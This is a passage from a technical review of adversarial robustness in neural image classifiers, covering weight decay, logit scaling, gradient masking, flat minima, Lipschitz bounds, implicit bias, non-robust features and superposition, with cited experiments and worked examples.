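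Weight decay usually makes the logits smaller, which corresponds to a lower value of a. PGD with the cross-entropy loss may therefore work better against a network trained with decay than against one trained without it, even if their boundaries are equally far from the data. Comparing the two networks under this attack would then understate the benefit of decay.

Defensive distillation, an early defence, relied on this effect. It trains the network with a softmax that divides the logits by a temperature T, then removes the division at test time. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that this makes the logits T times larger, so the loss gradients are almost always zero. Dividing the logits by T again when computing the attack restores the gradients.

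Croce and Hein found the same problem in a later CIFAR-10 classifier. At the original scale of the logits, almost every entry of the loss gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD had little effect. Dividing the logits by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. An attack on the difference between two logits avoids the softmax, but extreme rescaling of the logits could in principle defeat this attack too.

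Sometimes the attacker has to enlarge the logits instead. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) examines a defence that gives some training examples more weight than others and looked robust under ordinary PGD. Multiplying the model's logits by 10 while computing the attack made the attack more effective. This is probably because small logits spread probability over all the wrong classes, so the gradient points towards an average of them, while larger logits concentrate that probability on the most likely wrong class.

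Claims that a high training temperature improves robustness need the same scrutiny. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax* (2025) reports that networks trained at high temperatures withstand PGD well and have small input gradients, but a saturated loss would produce both results too. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) finds that changing the temperature of language classifiers at test time disrupts an attack's search, but that the attacker can undo this. It also reports that training at a high temperature gives a real gain against unfamiliar attacks, which it attributes to larger gaps between the logits. Larger gaps alone would not improve robustness, since scaling up the logits increases their slopes by the same factor.

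### Detecting gradient masking

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. They used a different remedy for each cause:

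- If an operation has no useful derivative, the attack keeps it in the forward pass and uses the derivative of a similar smooth function in the backward pass. Xie and colleagues used the same substitution when they trained ReLU networks with softplus gradients.
- If the defence is random, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws.
- If a long chain of computation makes the gradient vanish or explode, the attack optimises a different variable that avoids the chain.

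The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues did not depend on masking. Athalye and colleagues also list five signs of masking, which later researchers have used as a checklist:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the network's gradients succeeds more often than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some inputs.
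- Random sampling finds adversarial perturbations that a gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

The ReLU example above shows the fourth sign. The network misclassifies 10% of random points within the perturbation budget, but PGD started from the data point finds no adversarial example.

Passing the checklist does not rule out masking. Athalye and colleagues warned that the signs might not cover every case, and *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that the checklist is not a conclusive test, particularly for defences that add random noise inside the network. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, 2021) examines the attack's optimisation instead, defining six automatic indicators of a failed search, each with a suggested fix, and testing them on more than 15 models.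 AutoAttack with random restarts is a reasonable minimum for comparing networks that differ in weight decay or activation function.

### Why flat minima might be robust

A separate argument for robustness starts from the weights. In a linear model, changing the input by δ has the same effect as changing the weights:

wᵀ(x + δ) = (w + Δ)ᵀx,  with Δ = (wᵀδ/‖x‖²)x.

The length of Δ is at most ‖w‖‖δ‖/‖x‖. If the loss on this example stays low for every weight change up to that size, no δ of this length can raise it much. The argument also applies to changes in the features h that enter a deep network's last layer, because the logits are linear in h even though they are not linear in the input.

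Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, develop this idea. They measure the sharpness of the last layer, whose weights are W, relative to the size of those weights. For one example and the cross-entropy loss, their measure is

κ = ‖W‖² · ‖h‖² · Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ),

where pⱼ is the predicted probability of class j. The sum is largest when the network is undecided and approaches zero when it is certain.

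This formula does not include the correct label, so κ cannot be used to distinguish a confident correct prediction from a confident mistake. With two classes, for example, the second derivative of log(1 + exp(−m)) is 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ both at m = 10, where the network is confidently right, and at m = −10, where it is confidently wrong.

### Flat regions around adversarial examples

Walter and colleagues tracked the sharpness measure κ during a ten-step PGD attack on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Sharpness rose at first, peaked where the predicted class changed, then fell almost to zero, below its starting value, while the loss stayed high. They call the flat region beyond the decision boundary the "Uncanny Valley", and also found it in three other architectures and on CIFAR-100.

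"Flat" here means low curvature, not a small slope. At m = −10, the loss for the correct label has a slope of almost −1 with respect to m, which is close to the steepest it can be. Walter and colleagues write that gradients nearly vanish in these regions, but this holds only for the loss computed with the class the network wrongly predicts.

They also multiplied the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50 and measured how much a weak attack raised the loss. With larger factors, the loss surface became flatter and the loss rose less on most images. At a factor of 50, the loss in one example stayed almost constant along the attack's path and then rose sharply. Multiplying these weights is the logit scaling from the table above, so it doesn't move any decision boundary. The flatter network is more robust only by the paper's loss-based definition, which counts a network as robust if a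 perturbation raises the loss by no more than a chosen amount.

### What the flatness theory guarantees

The theory of Walter and colleagues applies only near points where κ has been measured, and it requires the features to change by at most L per unit of change in the input. Even if κ is zero, the guaranteed radius is finite and proportional to 1/L², so a flat last layer is little help if the earlier layers are steep. The argument for looking only at the last layer also relies on ReLU's second derivative being zero away from its corner, whereas smooth activations add curvature at every layer.

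Even the local guarantee from the background section fails as stated, because it omits the slope of the loss at individual examples. Opazo tested the effect of this omission by perturbing the last-layer features of five CIFAR-10 ResNets. For every image and every network, the loss rose by more than the curvature term allowed under perturbations of up to 0.3% of the features' length. At 0.1%, the missing slope term was typically about ten times the curvature term. With an allowed loss increase of 0.1, the radius computed from curvature alone was too large in 24% of cases.

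Opazo's corrected bound restores the slope. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features and D the largest distance between any two rows of W, a change of length r in the features raises the loss by at most

‖g‖r + D²r²/8.

This bound has the same form as that of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, with D²/4 in place of the largest eigenvalue. It is close to exact for very small perturbations, but is typically 38 times too large for perturbations that are 1% of the features' length. A guarantee about images still requires a value for L.

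Opazo also shows that κ can change while the network's predictions stay the same. Adding the same vector to every row of W shifts all the logits equally, which doesn't change the probabilities but can make ‖W‖ arbitrarily large. Weight decay shrinks this shared component, so κ may fall during training partly because of a change that doesn't affect predictions.

### Evidence on flatness and robustness

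*Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* reports that more robust networks generally lie in flatter minima, and that robust overfitting makes the minima sharper. But the paper measures the flatness of the loss on adversarially perturbed images. This measure already includes the input perturbation, so a flat loss on clean images is a weaker property.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) seeks flat minima by lowering the worst loss within a small distance of the current weights. Zhang, He and colleagues found that SAM can improve adversarial robustness without adversarial examples in training. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) argues that data augmentation flattens the loss with respect to the input, and that this also flattens it with respect to the weights. A robustness guarantee based on flat minima would need the converse,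 that flatness with respect to the weights implies flatness with respect to the input.

A larger comparison gives less support for flatness. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023), Kim, Park and colleagues trained 1,344 networks on CIFAR-10 with different architectures, training methods, batch sizes and other settings. They tested how well various measures correlated with the robust generalisation gap, which is robust accuracy on training images minus robust accuracy on test images. Most sharpness measures had little correlation with the gap. Among networks that were trained without early stopping and fitted the perturbed training images well, those in flatter minima tended to have larger gaps. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) also describes synthetic tasks in which both sharp and flat networks generalise perfectly, so sharp minima are not always harmful.

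### Stable training and stable predictions

Weight decay can also make training more stable, which is easy to confuse with robustness. On a quadratic loss with curvature s, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηs, so the steps diverge if s is greater than 2/η. In neural networks, sharpness often grows during training until it reaches about 2/η and then stays near that value, which is called the edge of stability.

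Saether and colleagues trained small networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images to study how weight decay changes this regime. In their fully connected networks, strong decay kept sharpness well below 2/η. In convolutional networks, sharpness still reached 2/η, but decay damped its oscillations. Even where sharpness levelled off early, individual training steps often raised the loss. Low sharpness was therefore not a reliable sign of stable training, let alone of robustness, which the experiments did not test.

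Saether and colleagues also found that weight decay made the outputs less sensitive to changes in the weights. This does not imply that the outputs are less sensitive to the input. In a linear model wᵀx, for example, the derivative with respect to the weights is x, while the derivative with respect to the input is w.

The two sensitivities are connected in a deep network, though. If W₁ is the first layer's weight matrix and G the matrix of the output's derivatives with respect to its entries, the chain rule gives

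‖∇f(x)‖₂ ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ · ‖G‖_F / ‖x‖₂.

Weight decay could therefore reduce the input gradient by lowering both factors in the numerator. But this limits the slope only at x, and the one-dimensional example above shows how quickly the slope can change nearby.

### Large layer norms in robust networks

The product bounds in the weight decay section suggest that large layer norms make a network fragile. Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, argue that this does not follow, because large layer norms do not always give the network a large global Lipschitz constant, and a network with a large global constant is not always steep near the data.

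For the first point, they prove that a ReLU network can have arbitrarily large layer norms and a Lipschitz constant of zero. An example is ReLU(−M · ReLU(Mx)), which is zero for every x and every positive M. For the second, they prove that a perfectly robust network can have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant if points of different classes are more than twice the perturbation budget apart. Suppose one class lies below x = −0.1, the other lies above x = 0.1, and the score is 1000x, clipped to between −1 and 1. The Lipschitz constant is 1,000, but an attacker with a budget of 0.05 cannot reach the steep part from any data point. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the steep part lay within the budget.

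Liang and Huang also trained four types of network on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples, at several strengths of weight decay. Robust accuracy was close to zero at 4/255 and 8/255, so they compared the networks under AutoAttack at 1/255.

| Network | λ = 0 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2% | 60.3% | 60.6% | 60.5% | 56.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0% | 40.9% | 33.9% | 33.7% | 28.2% |
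| SENet-18 | 35.7% | 34.8% | 37.0% | 32.8% | 23.5% |
| RegNetX-200MF | 34.8% | 31.0% | 30.0% | 30.3% | 23.7% |

Compared with no decay, the strongest decay lowered robust accuracy by 4 to 12 points but raised clean accuracy by 1 to 2 points. The differences at weaker settings are irregular and could be due to chance. Limiting the singular values directly raised the ResNet's robust accuracy to 43.2% at the best limit, but every limit tested lowered VGG-11's. Liang and Huang suggest that a network with constrained weights may have to become steeper near the data to stay accurate, but they do not test this.

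Adversarially trained versions of the four networks had layer norms similar to or larger than those of the ordinary networks. This contradicts the idea that robustness requires small layer norms. The result is weaker evidence about steepness, because batch normalisation rescales the output of many of these layers.

A small Lipschitz constant did not ensure robustness either. Liang and Huang ran AutoAttack on a published CIFAR-10 network whose convolutional layers all had a spectral norm of at most 1. Its accuracy was 72.2% on clean images and 8.4% under attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Spectral norms limit the effect of ℓ2 perturbations, but this ℓ∞ budget allows perturbations with a large ℓ2 norm, so the network would need large margins to resist them.

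### Lipschitz constants as predictors of robustness

The certified radius depends on the margin as well as the Lipschitz constant, so a network with a smaller constant does not necessarily have a larger radius. In *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018), a regularised CIFAR-10 network had an estimated constant of 1.32, compared with 13.70 for an undefended one. The guaranteed radius would be about ten times larger only if the margins stayed the same and the estimates were true upper bounds. Estimates from test images can be too low because they can miss steeper points.

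Estimates near the data can still be informative. In *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024), residual and fully connected networks with lower estimated constants had higher robust accuracy. Differences in these estimates are harder to use among networks that are already robust. In *RobustBench* (2020), robust networks with the same architecture all had local constants of the same order of magnitude.

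*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) argues that local steepness mainly determines whether a prediction changes under attack. Robust accuracy also requires the prediction to be correct. For example, a classifier that predicts the same class for every image has a Lipschitz constant of zero, but is right on only 10% of CIFAR-10 images.

Kim and colleagues tested several of these measures on their 1,344 networks. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with the robust generalisation gap. A value of 1 means that the measure and the gap put the networks in the same order, and −1 means that they put them in opposite orders. The second column compares only networks with the same architecture.

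| Measure on training images | All networks | Same architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | −0.13 | 0.03 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | −0.23 | −0.24 |
| Sharpness in the weights | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Input gradient norm | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| Loss under PGD | −0.78 | −0.78 |

The product of spectral norms, which bounds the Lipschitz constant, was almost useless for ranking networks. The product of Frobenius norms did better within one architecture, where networks with smaller weights had smaller gaps, as one would hope when using weight decay. The local Lipschitz estimate predicted robust accuracy better than it predicted the gap.

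The negative correlation for the input gradient means that networks with smaller gradients on training images tended to have larger gaps. Loss saturation explains part of this, because a network that fits the perturbed training images very closely has small loss gradients on those images. But among networks with similar losses under PGD, the gradient norm was still the best predictor of the gap, with a correlation of −0.35.

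*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) gives a more extreme example of a misleading measure. Networks adversarially trained on random labels cannot generalise, yet they sometimes scored lower on standard complexity measures than networks trained on the correct labels.

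## Fragility that small weights and smoothness leave in place

A linear classifier with small weights can be fragile even though it has no curvature. This fragility comes partly from the data and partly from which network training finds among the many that fit the data.

### Many small changes to a linear score

Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, an attacker can shift a linear score wᵀx by ε‖w‖₁, as derived earlier. Goodfellow and colleagues write this as εmn, where n is the number of input entries and m is the average size of a weight. For a fixed m, the shift grows in proportion to n, even though the budget for each entry stays the same. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 entries and a budget of 8/255, the shift is about 96m. If all the weights are equally large and changes of the same size have random signs, the changes mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about 55 times smaller.

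A larger n does not by itself make a classifier more fragile. Suppose we enlarge each pixel into a block of four and divide its weights by four. The image now has 12,288 entries, but the score and ε‖w‖₁ are unchanged, so the classifier is exactly as fragile under an ℓ∞ budget. The weight decay penalty still falls to a quarter of its earlier value.

Input dimension affects adversarial sensitivity when each entry adds a little independent evidence. Suppose each of 3,072 entries has mean +0.009 in class A and −0.009 in class B, about 2.3 steps on the 0-to-255 scale, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.25. A single entry barely distinguishes the classes, but the average of all entries has a noise standard deviation of only 0.0045, so its sign gives the right class 97.7% of the time. An attacker who can change each entry by up to 8/255 can shift the mean of this average for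 class A from 0.009 to −0.022, which reduces accuracy to below one in a million. With only one entry, the same clean accuracy would require a mean of 0.5, and the same attack would lower accuracy only to 97.0%.

No other classifier could do better on the 3,072 entries, because moving every entry by 0.009 against its class gives both classes exactly the same distribution. Neither weight decay nor a different activation function can help with this. Real images also contain stronger evidence of their class. Without it, adversarial training could not work as well as it does on CIFAR-10.

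Goodfellow and colleagues claimed that neural networks are fragile for the same reason as linear models, and supported this by showing that a single step along the sign of the gradient was enough to fool them. On MNIST with a budget of 0.25, this attack caused 89.4% error in a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. The linear account fits later networks less well. One step was far less effective than twenty against the normally trained ResNet-18 of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, so the loss was not close to linear even within a small budget. The linear account does explain why removing curvature, as Srinivas and colleagues did with softplus, can leave a network almost as easy to fool.

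Goodfellow and colleagues also tried weight decay on the maxout network. Adversarial training with ε = 0.25 worked well, but an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left the network stuck at over 5% training error. Smaller coefficients allowed it to train but did not improve it. In logistic regression, adversarial training places ε‖w‖₁ inside the loss, so the term has little effect on examples the model already classifies with a wide margin. A separate penalty still pushes the weights toward zero however wide the margins are.

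Training on random noise of the same size also gave little protection. The error under the one-step attack was 86.2%, compared with 17.9% after adversarial training.

### Why training can settle on a fragile network

Training can miss robust networks even when the data allow them. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, prove this for two-layer ReLU networks under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They build on a theorem by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky. Once such a network classifies every training point correctly under the logistic or exponential loss, its weights grow without limit, but their direction converges. The limit satisfies the first-order conditions, known as the KKT conditions, for the problem

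minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢN(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training point i,

where θ contains all the weights and biases and N(x) is the output. Rescaling θ does not change the sign of N, so only the direction affects predictions.

Gradient training therefore favours small norms even without weight decay, and decay favours them too. Where the loss plus (λ/2)‖θ‖² has zero gradient, θ is a sum of the gradients of yᵢN(xᵢ) with non-negative coefficients, which is also one of the KKT conditions. The theorem does not cover training with decay, but given this similarity, there is little reason to expect decay to make the network more robust here.

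Vardi and colleagues give an example in which smaller weights make a network more fragile. There are d training points, half in each class. Point xᵢ has the value √d in entry i and zero elsewhere. Two networks each have one hidden unit per point, with output weight yⱼ for unit j:

- The robust network gives unit j the incoming weights 2xⱼ/d and a bias of −1.
- The smaller network gives it the incoming weights xⱼ/d and no bias.

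Both networks output exactly yᵢ at xᵢ. In the robust network, the bias keeps every other unit off until the input moves a distance of √d/2 towards that unit's point. In the smaller network, every other unit sits exactly at its threshold, so an attacker can switch on all d/2 units of the opposite class at once, each by a tiny amount.

The table shows this calculation for d = 3,072, where each input has length 55.4. In the last row, the robust network uses softplus (β = 1) instead of ReLU.

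| Network | Squared weight norm | Steepest slope next to a training point | Length that can flip the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, ReLU | 6,148 | 0.036 | 27.7 |
| Smaller weights, ReLU | 3,073 | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| Robust weights, softplus | 6,148 | 0.54 | 1.9 |

The smaller network has half the squared weight norm of the other, and the product of its layers' spectral norms is also half as large (1 compared with 2). But it is 20 times as steep near the data, so choosing the network with the lower weight penalty or the lower product bound would mean choosing the steeper one.

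Replacing the robust network's ReLU with softplus also makes it fragile again. The network still outputs exactly yᵢ at every training point, but each of the other 3,071 units now has a slope of 0.27 where ReLU had zero, so an attacker can change all their outputs at once. With β = 10, that slope is only 0.00005, and the network remains about as robust as with ReLU.

The theorem shows that much smaller perturbations can flip the outputs of trained networks than those of the most robust networks. It assumes m nearly orthogonal inputs of length √d, with m at most about d/(3p), where p is one more than the largest inner product between two different inputs. If each class contains a fixed share of the inputs, a perturbation of length of order √(d/m) along the single direction Σ yᵢxᵢ is enough to flip the network's output on every input. When m is proportional to d, this length does not grow with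 d, whereas flipping the most robust networks takes a perturbation of order √d.

Vardi and colleagues ran experiments on up to d^1.5 random points, well past the limit on m. At least 92% of the points lay on or close to the margin, and a single perturbation much shorter than √d flipped the predicted labels of all of these. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

That result concerns only training points. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends it to new inputs from k clusters with nearly orthogonal centres of length √d. Every network that satisfies the KKT conditions classifies new inputs accurately, but a perturbation of order √(d/k) changes its classifications. A more robust network exists that withstands perturbations of length √d/8. Near an input from one cluster, the robust network responds only to that cluster's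 direction, while the trained one responds to all k. The clusters are far apart, so when they are also compact, copying the label of the nearest training point is accurate, and fooling this rule takes a perturbation of order √d.

### Directions in which the data do not vary

L2 regularisation does help against a different kind of perturbation. Suppose all the training inputs lie in a linear subspace. The gradient with respect to a hidden unit's incoming weights is a sum of training inputs, so it lies in that subspace too. Fitting the data therefore leaves the part of the weight vector outside the subspace at its random initial value.

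Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, show that this leftover makes the network steep in directions that have nothing to do with the label. They train only the first of two layers. If ℓ of the d input dimensions lie outside the subspace and k of the m hidden units are on, the gradient outside the subspace is, with high probability, at least

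√(kℓ / (2md)).

In CIFAR-10, 216 directions contain 95% of the variance. If the images lay entirely within those directions and half the units were on, the bound would be 0.48.

At every step, weight decay shrinks the component of the initial weights outside the data subspace, and the loss gradient from the data does not counteract this. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴, only 1.3% of that component remains after 87,000 steps. Starting from smaller weights also reduces it. On MNIST images reduced to 32 dimensions, Melamed and colleagues found that a smaller initial first layer increased the distance to the decision boundary outside the subspace but had almost no effect on attacks within it. They also show that L2 regularisation moves the boundary away from the data in sets of 7 and 25 points.

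A steep gradient does not prove that a small perturbation can change the class. The theorem that does prove it requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which allows fewer than ten hidden units at the dimension of CIFAR-10. Melamed and colleagues describe this restriction as a limitation of their proof technique.

The benefit of L2 regularisation here is compatible with the results of Vardi and Frei. At a KKT point, every hidden unit's incoming weights are a linear combination of training inputs, so they have no component outside the span of those inputs for weight decay to remove. The perturbation Σ yᵢxᵢ also lies in that span. Weight decay can flatten the network in directions where the data do not vary, but those theorems describe fragility in directions where they do.

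### An activation that ignores weak matches

Changing the activation function can also change which solution training finds. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, consider K compact clusters whose centres have length 1 and are exactly orthogonal, divided between two classes. They replace ReLU with

ReLU(wᵀx)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1),

which is ordinary ReLU at p = 1. For larger p, a unit's output falls more quickly as the angle between x and w grows.

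A ReLU classifier whose units point along the average of each class fails at a perturbation length of about 1/√K, which is 0.1 for K = 100. A classifier with one unit per cluster and p of at least 2 withstands perturbations up to a length of about 0.71. No classifier can do better, because this is half the distance between two cluster centres.

The power affects how small responses add up. If a perturbation of length δ is spread equally over the K₂ cluster centres of the opposite class, each of their units receives δ/√K₂. With one ReLU unit per cluster, the outputs add up to δ√K₂, which grows with the number of clusters. At p = 2 they add up to δ², however many clusters there are. The bias of −1 in the robust network of Vardi and colleagues also stops many weak matches from adding up.

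Min and Vidal only conjecture that training finds these two classifiers. They prove part of the conjecture for an early phase of training from very small weights. At p = 1, units near the class average stay near it, while at p ≥ 3, other units cannot move closer to it. In experiments with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, ReLU units aligned with the two class averages, while units with p = 3 aligned with all ten centres and the network was much more robust. *Feature Averaging* (2024) argues that such averaging is a key cause of fragility in deep networks in general.

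Min and Vidal also trained networks to tell odd from even MNIST digits, and robustness under a strong ℓ∞ attack rose with p. But the units did not learn individual digits, so the theory does not explain this gain.

For p ≥ 2 this activation has a continuous derivative, so it counts as smooth, but its curvature is not low. At p = 3, the second derivative grows without limit. The benefit comes from suppressing weak matches, whereas softplus with β = 1 lets more of them through.

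### Predictive features that people do not notice

These theorems concern simple artificial data in which a robust classifier exists. In real images, the patterns that best predict the label may be fragile. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f of the input, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, and robustly useful if that average stays positive under the worst allowed perturbation of each input. In the example with 3,072 weak entries, the mean of those entries is a useful feature but not a robustly useful one at a perturbation size of 8/255.

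To test whether networks learn such features from real images, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. They took a training image and chose a target class for it.
2. They added a small perturbation that made a normally trained network predict the target class.
3. They labelled the perturbed image with the target class, although to a person it still showed the original one.
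4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

They chose targets either at random or by a fixed rule that assigned all images of a given class the same wrong class. The table gives accuracy on the unmodified test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
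| Perturbed, fixed target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Under the fixed rule, the visible content of each training image is paired with the wrong label, so a network that relied on it would do worse than guessing. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the class of real images.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment. For each original image, they started from an unrelated image and optimised it to produce nearly the same last-layer activations in an adversarially trained network. A network trained on these new images in the ordinary way had good accuracy on both clean and attacked test images. When they used a normally trained network to construct the images, the network trained on them was accurate but hardly robust. Changing the training data therefore changed robustness, even though the training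 procedure stayed the same.

In one reply that Ilyas and colleagues discuss, Gabriel Goh showed that some robust information leaks into the random-target set and accounts for a small part of the test accuracy of networks trained on it. The fixed-target set is less open to this objection, because leaked information would point to the wrong class. In another reply, Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that do not transfer between networks, and a new network could not learn to classify real images from them. Predictive features are therefore not the only source of adversarial examples, as Ilyas and colleagues accept.

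*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) agrees that these features are not just a result of overfitting to one training set, but calls for a theory of when such patterns are artefacts. It also cites an experiment in which people were shown adversarial images and given a choice of labels. For most of the images, they picked the computer's label at a rate well above chance. Some of these patterns may therefore be more recognisable to people than the term "non-robust" suggests.

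### What weight decay can and cannot select

Weight decay can reduce a classifier's reliance on a fragile feature if that feature is small in scale. Suppose a classifier has two independent Gaussian features. The first has mean ±1 and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean ±0.1 and standard deviation 0.05. The second is the better predictor, but an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.25 is enough to reverse it. A least-squares classifier with the penalty c‖w‖² gives each feature a weight proportional to its mean divided by (variance + c).

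| Training | Weights, up to scale | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decay | (1, 40) | 98.7% | 1.3% |
| c = 0.1 | (0.91, 0.98) | 86.6% | 77.0% |
| c = 0.1, features standardised first | (1, 40) | 98.7% | 1.3% |

Decay greatly improves robustness in the second row, at the cost of 12 points of clean accuracy. In the third row, we first divide each feature by its standard deviation, which is common practice. Both features then have variance 1, decay shrinks both weights by the same factor, and the benefit disappears. (The table converts the weights back to the original units, in which the attacker still has a budget of 0.25.)

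The penalty depends on the size of the numbers that represent a feature, so it would treat a feature that people rely on the same as one they cannot see. A smoother activation function would not help either, since this classifier is already linear. Adversarial training adds information about which changes should not matter. In a Gaussian model, Ilyas and colleagues show that as the budget of an ℓ2 adversary grows, the fitted covariance matrix moves towards a multiple of the identity, which lowers the weight on fragile directions.

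### Weak features that training learns first

Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks can learn fragile features, but did not explain why networks would learn them instead of robust ones when both are available. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, prove that this happens in a two-layer convolutional network trained on images made of patches. A few patches contain a strong feature of the class, such as a cat's ear, and many contain a weak one, such as its fur texture. The network uses a smoothed ReLU that is zero for negative inputs, proportional to z^q for small positive inputs z, and linear for larger ones.

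Early in training, the pre-activations lie in the curved part of the activation function. The network then learns each feature at a rate proportional to the sum, over the patches containing it, of its strength raised to the power q. In Li and Li's simulation, q is 3, the strong feature appears in one patch with strength 2, and the weak feature appears in fifteen patches with strength 1. The sums are 8 and 15, so the network learns the weak feature faster. Once it has done so, the training loss is almost zero and little pressure remains to learn the strong feature. Li and Li prove that ordinary training then gives nearly perfect clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy.

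Their activation is smooth, so smoothness alone does not prevent this outcome, but the exponent might. At q = 5, the sums in the simulation would be 32 and 15, and the strong feature would grow faster. This agrees with Min and Vidal's result for higher powers, although Li and Li's theorem assumes data for which the weak feature outgrows the strong one at the chosen q.

Adversarial training changes which features a network mainly learns. In the simulation, the attacker has a budget of 1.2, which is enough to erase a weak feature of strength 1 but only reduces a strong feature from 2 to 0.8. The network first learned the weak feature, and its robust accuracy stayed at zero. After about 150 epochs, it learned the weak feature more slowly and began to learn the strong one, and its robust accuracy started to rise. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, normally trained networks also learned mainly fragile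 features, and adversarial training shifted them towards robust ones.

### More features than dimensions

A network could also be fragile because of how it stores its features, even if each feature is robust on its own. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then cannot all be orthogonal, so activating one feature slightly activates others. On ordinary inputs, only a few features are active, and a negative bias can suppress this interference. But an attacker can activate many features slightly, so that their interference adds up in the targeted feature.

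Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested how superposition affects adversarial vulnerability in small models that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them with ReLU(WᵀWx + b). They varied superposition by changing how often each feature was active, because models store more features when each is rarer. Across 30 models, an ℓ2 attack of 10% of the average input length did more damage as superposition increased. Vulnerability dipped where the models arranged features in opposite pairs, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number.

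Adversarial training also reduced superposition. A normally trained model had about twice as much interference between features as a robust one. But the robust models withstood attacks better than expected from their level of superposition, which is further evidence that the arrangement of features matters.

Gorton and Lewis measure superposition as ‖W‖_F² divided by the number of dimensions. This approximates the number of features stored per dimension, because each stored feature has a direction of length about 1. Weight decay also penalises ‖W‖_F², so strong enough decay should reduce superposition in these models, but it would do so by making them drop features or store them too weakly to reconstruct. Gorton and Lewis did not vary weight decay, so this remains a prediction.

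The evidence from real networks is less direct because nobody knows the true features of an image classifier. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks for ImageNet. These autoencoders reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of learned directions. The reconstructions were better for networks that had undergone stronger adversarial training, which is consistent with those networks having less superposition. But activations that vary mainly along a few directions would also be easier to reconstruct. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in these networks, so they did not show that superposition makes the networks fragile.

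The activation function might affect how much interference gets through. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) calls it an open question whether networks use interference or suppress it with non-linear operations such as ReLU. If they suppress it, a gently curved activation could let more of it through, as in the softplus example above.

### Large models

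Large language models commonly combine weight decay with smooth activations, but people can still find prompts that make such models produce output their developers trained them to refuse. These attacks replace or add words, so a limit on how quickly the output changes under small numerical perturbations would not rule them out.

Image models allow a more direct test, because the perturbations have a fixed size limit. The normally trained Swin-B described earlier, a large transformer with smooth activations, failed completely against perturbations of 1/255, the smallest change an 8-bit image can record.
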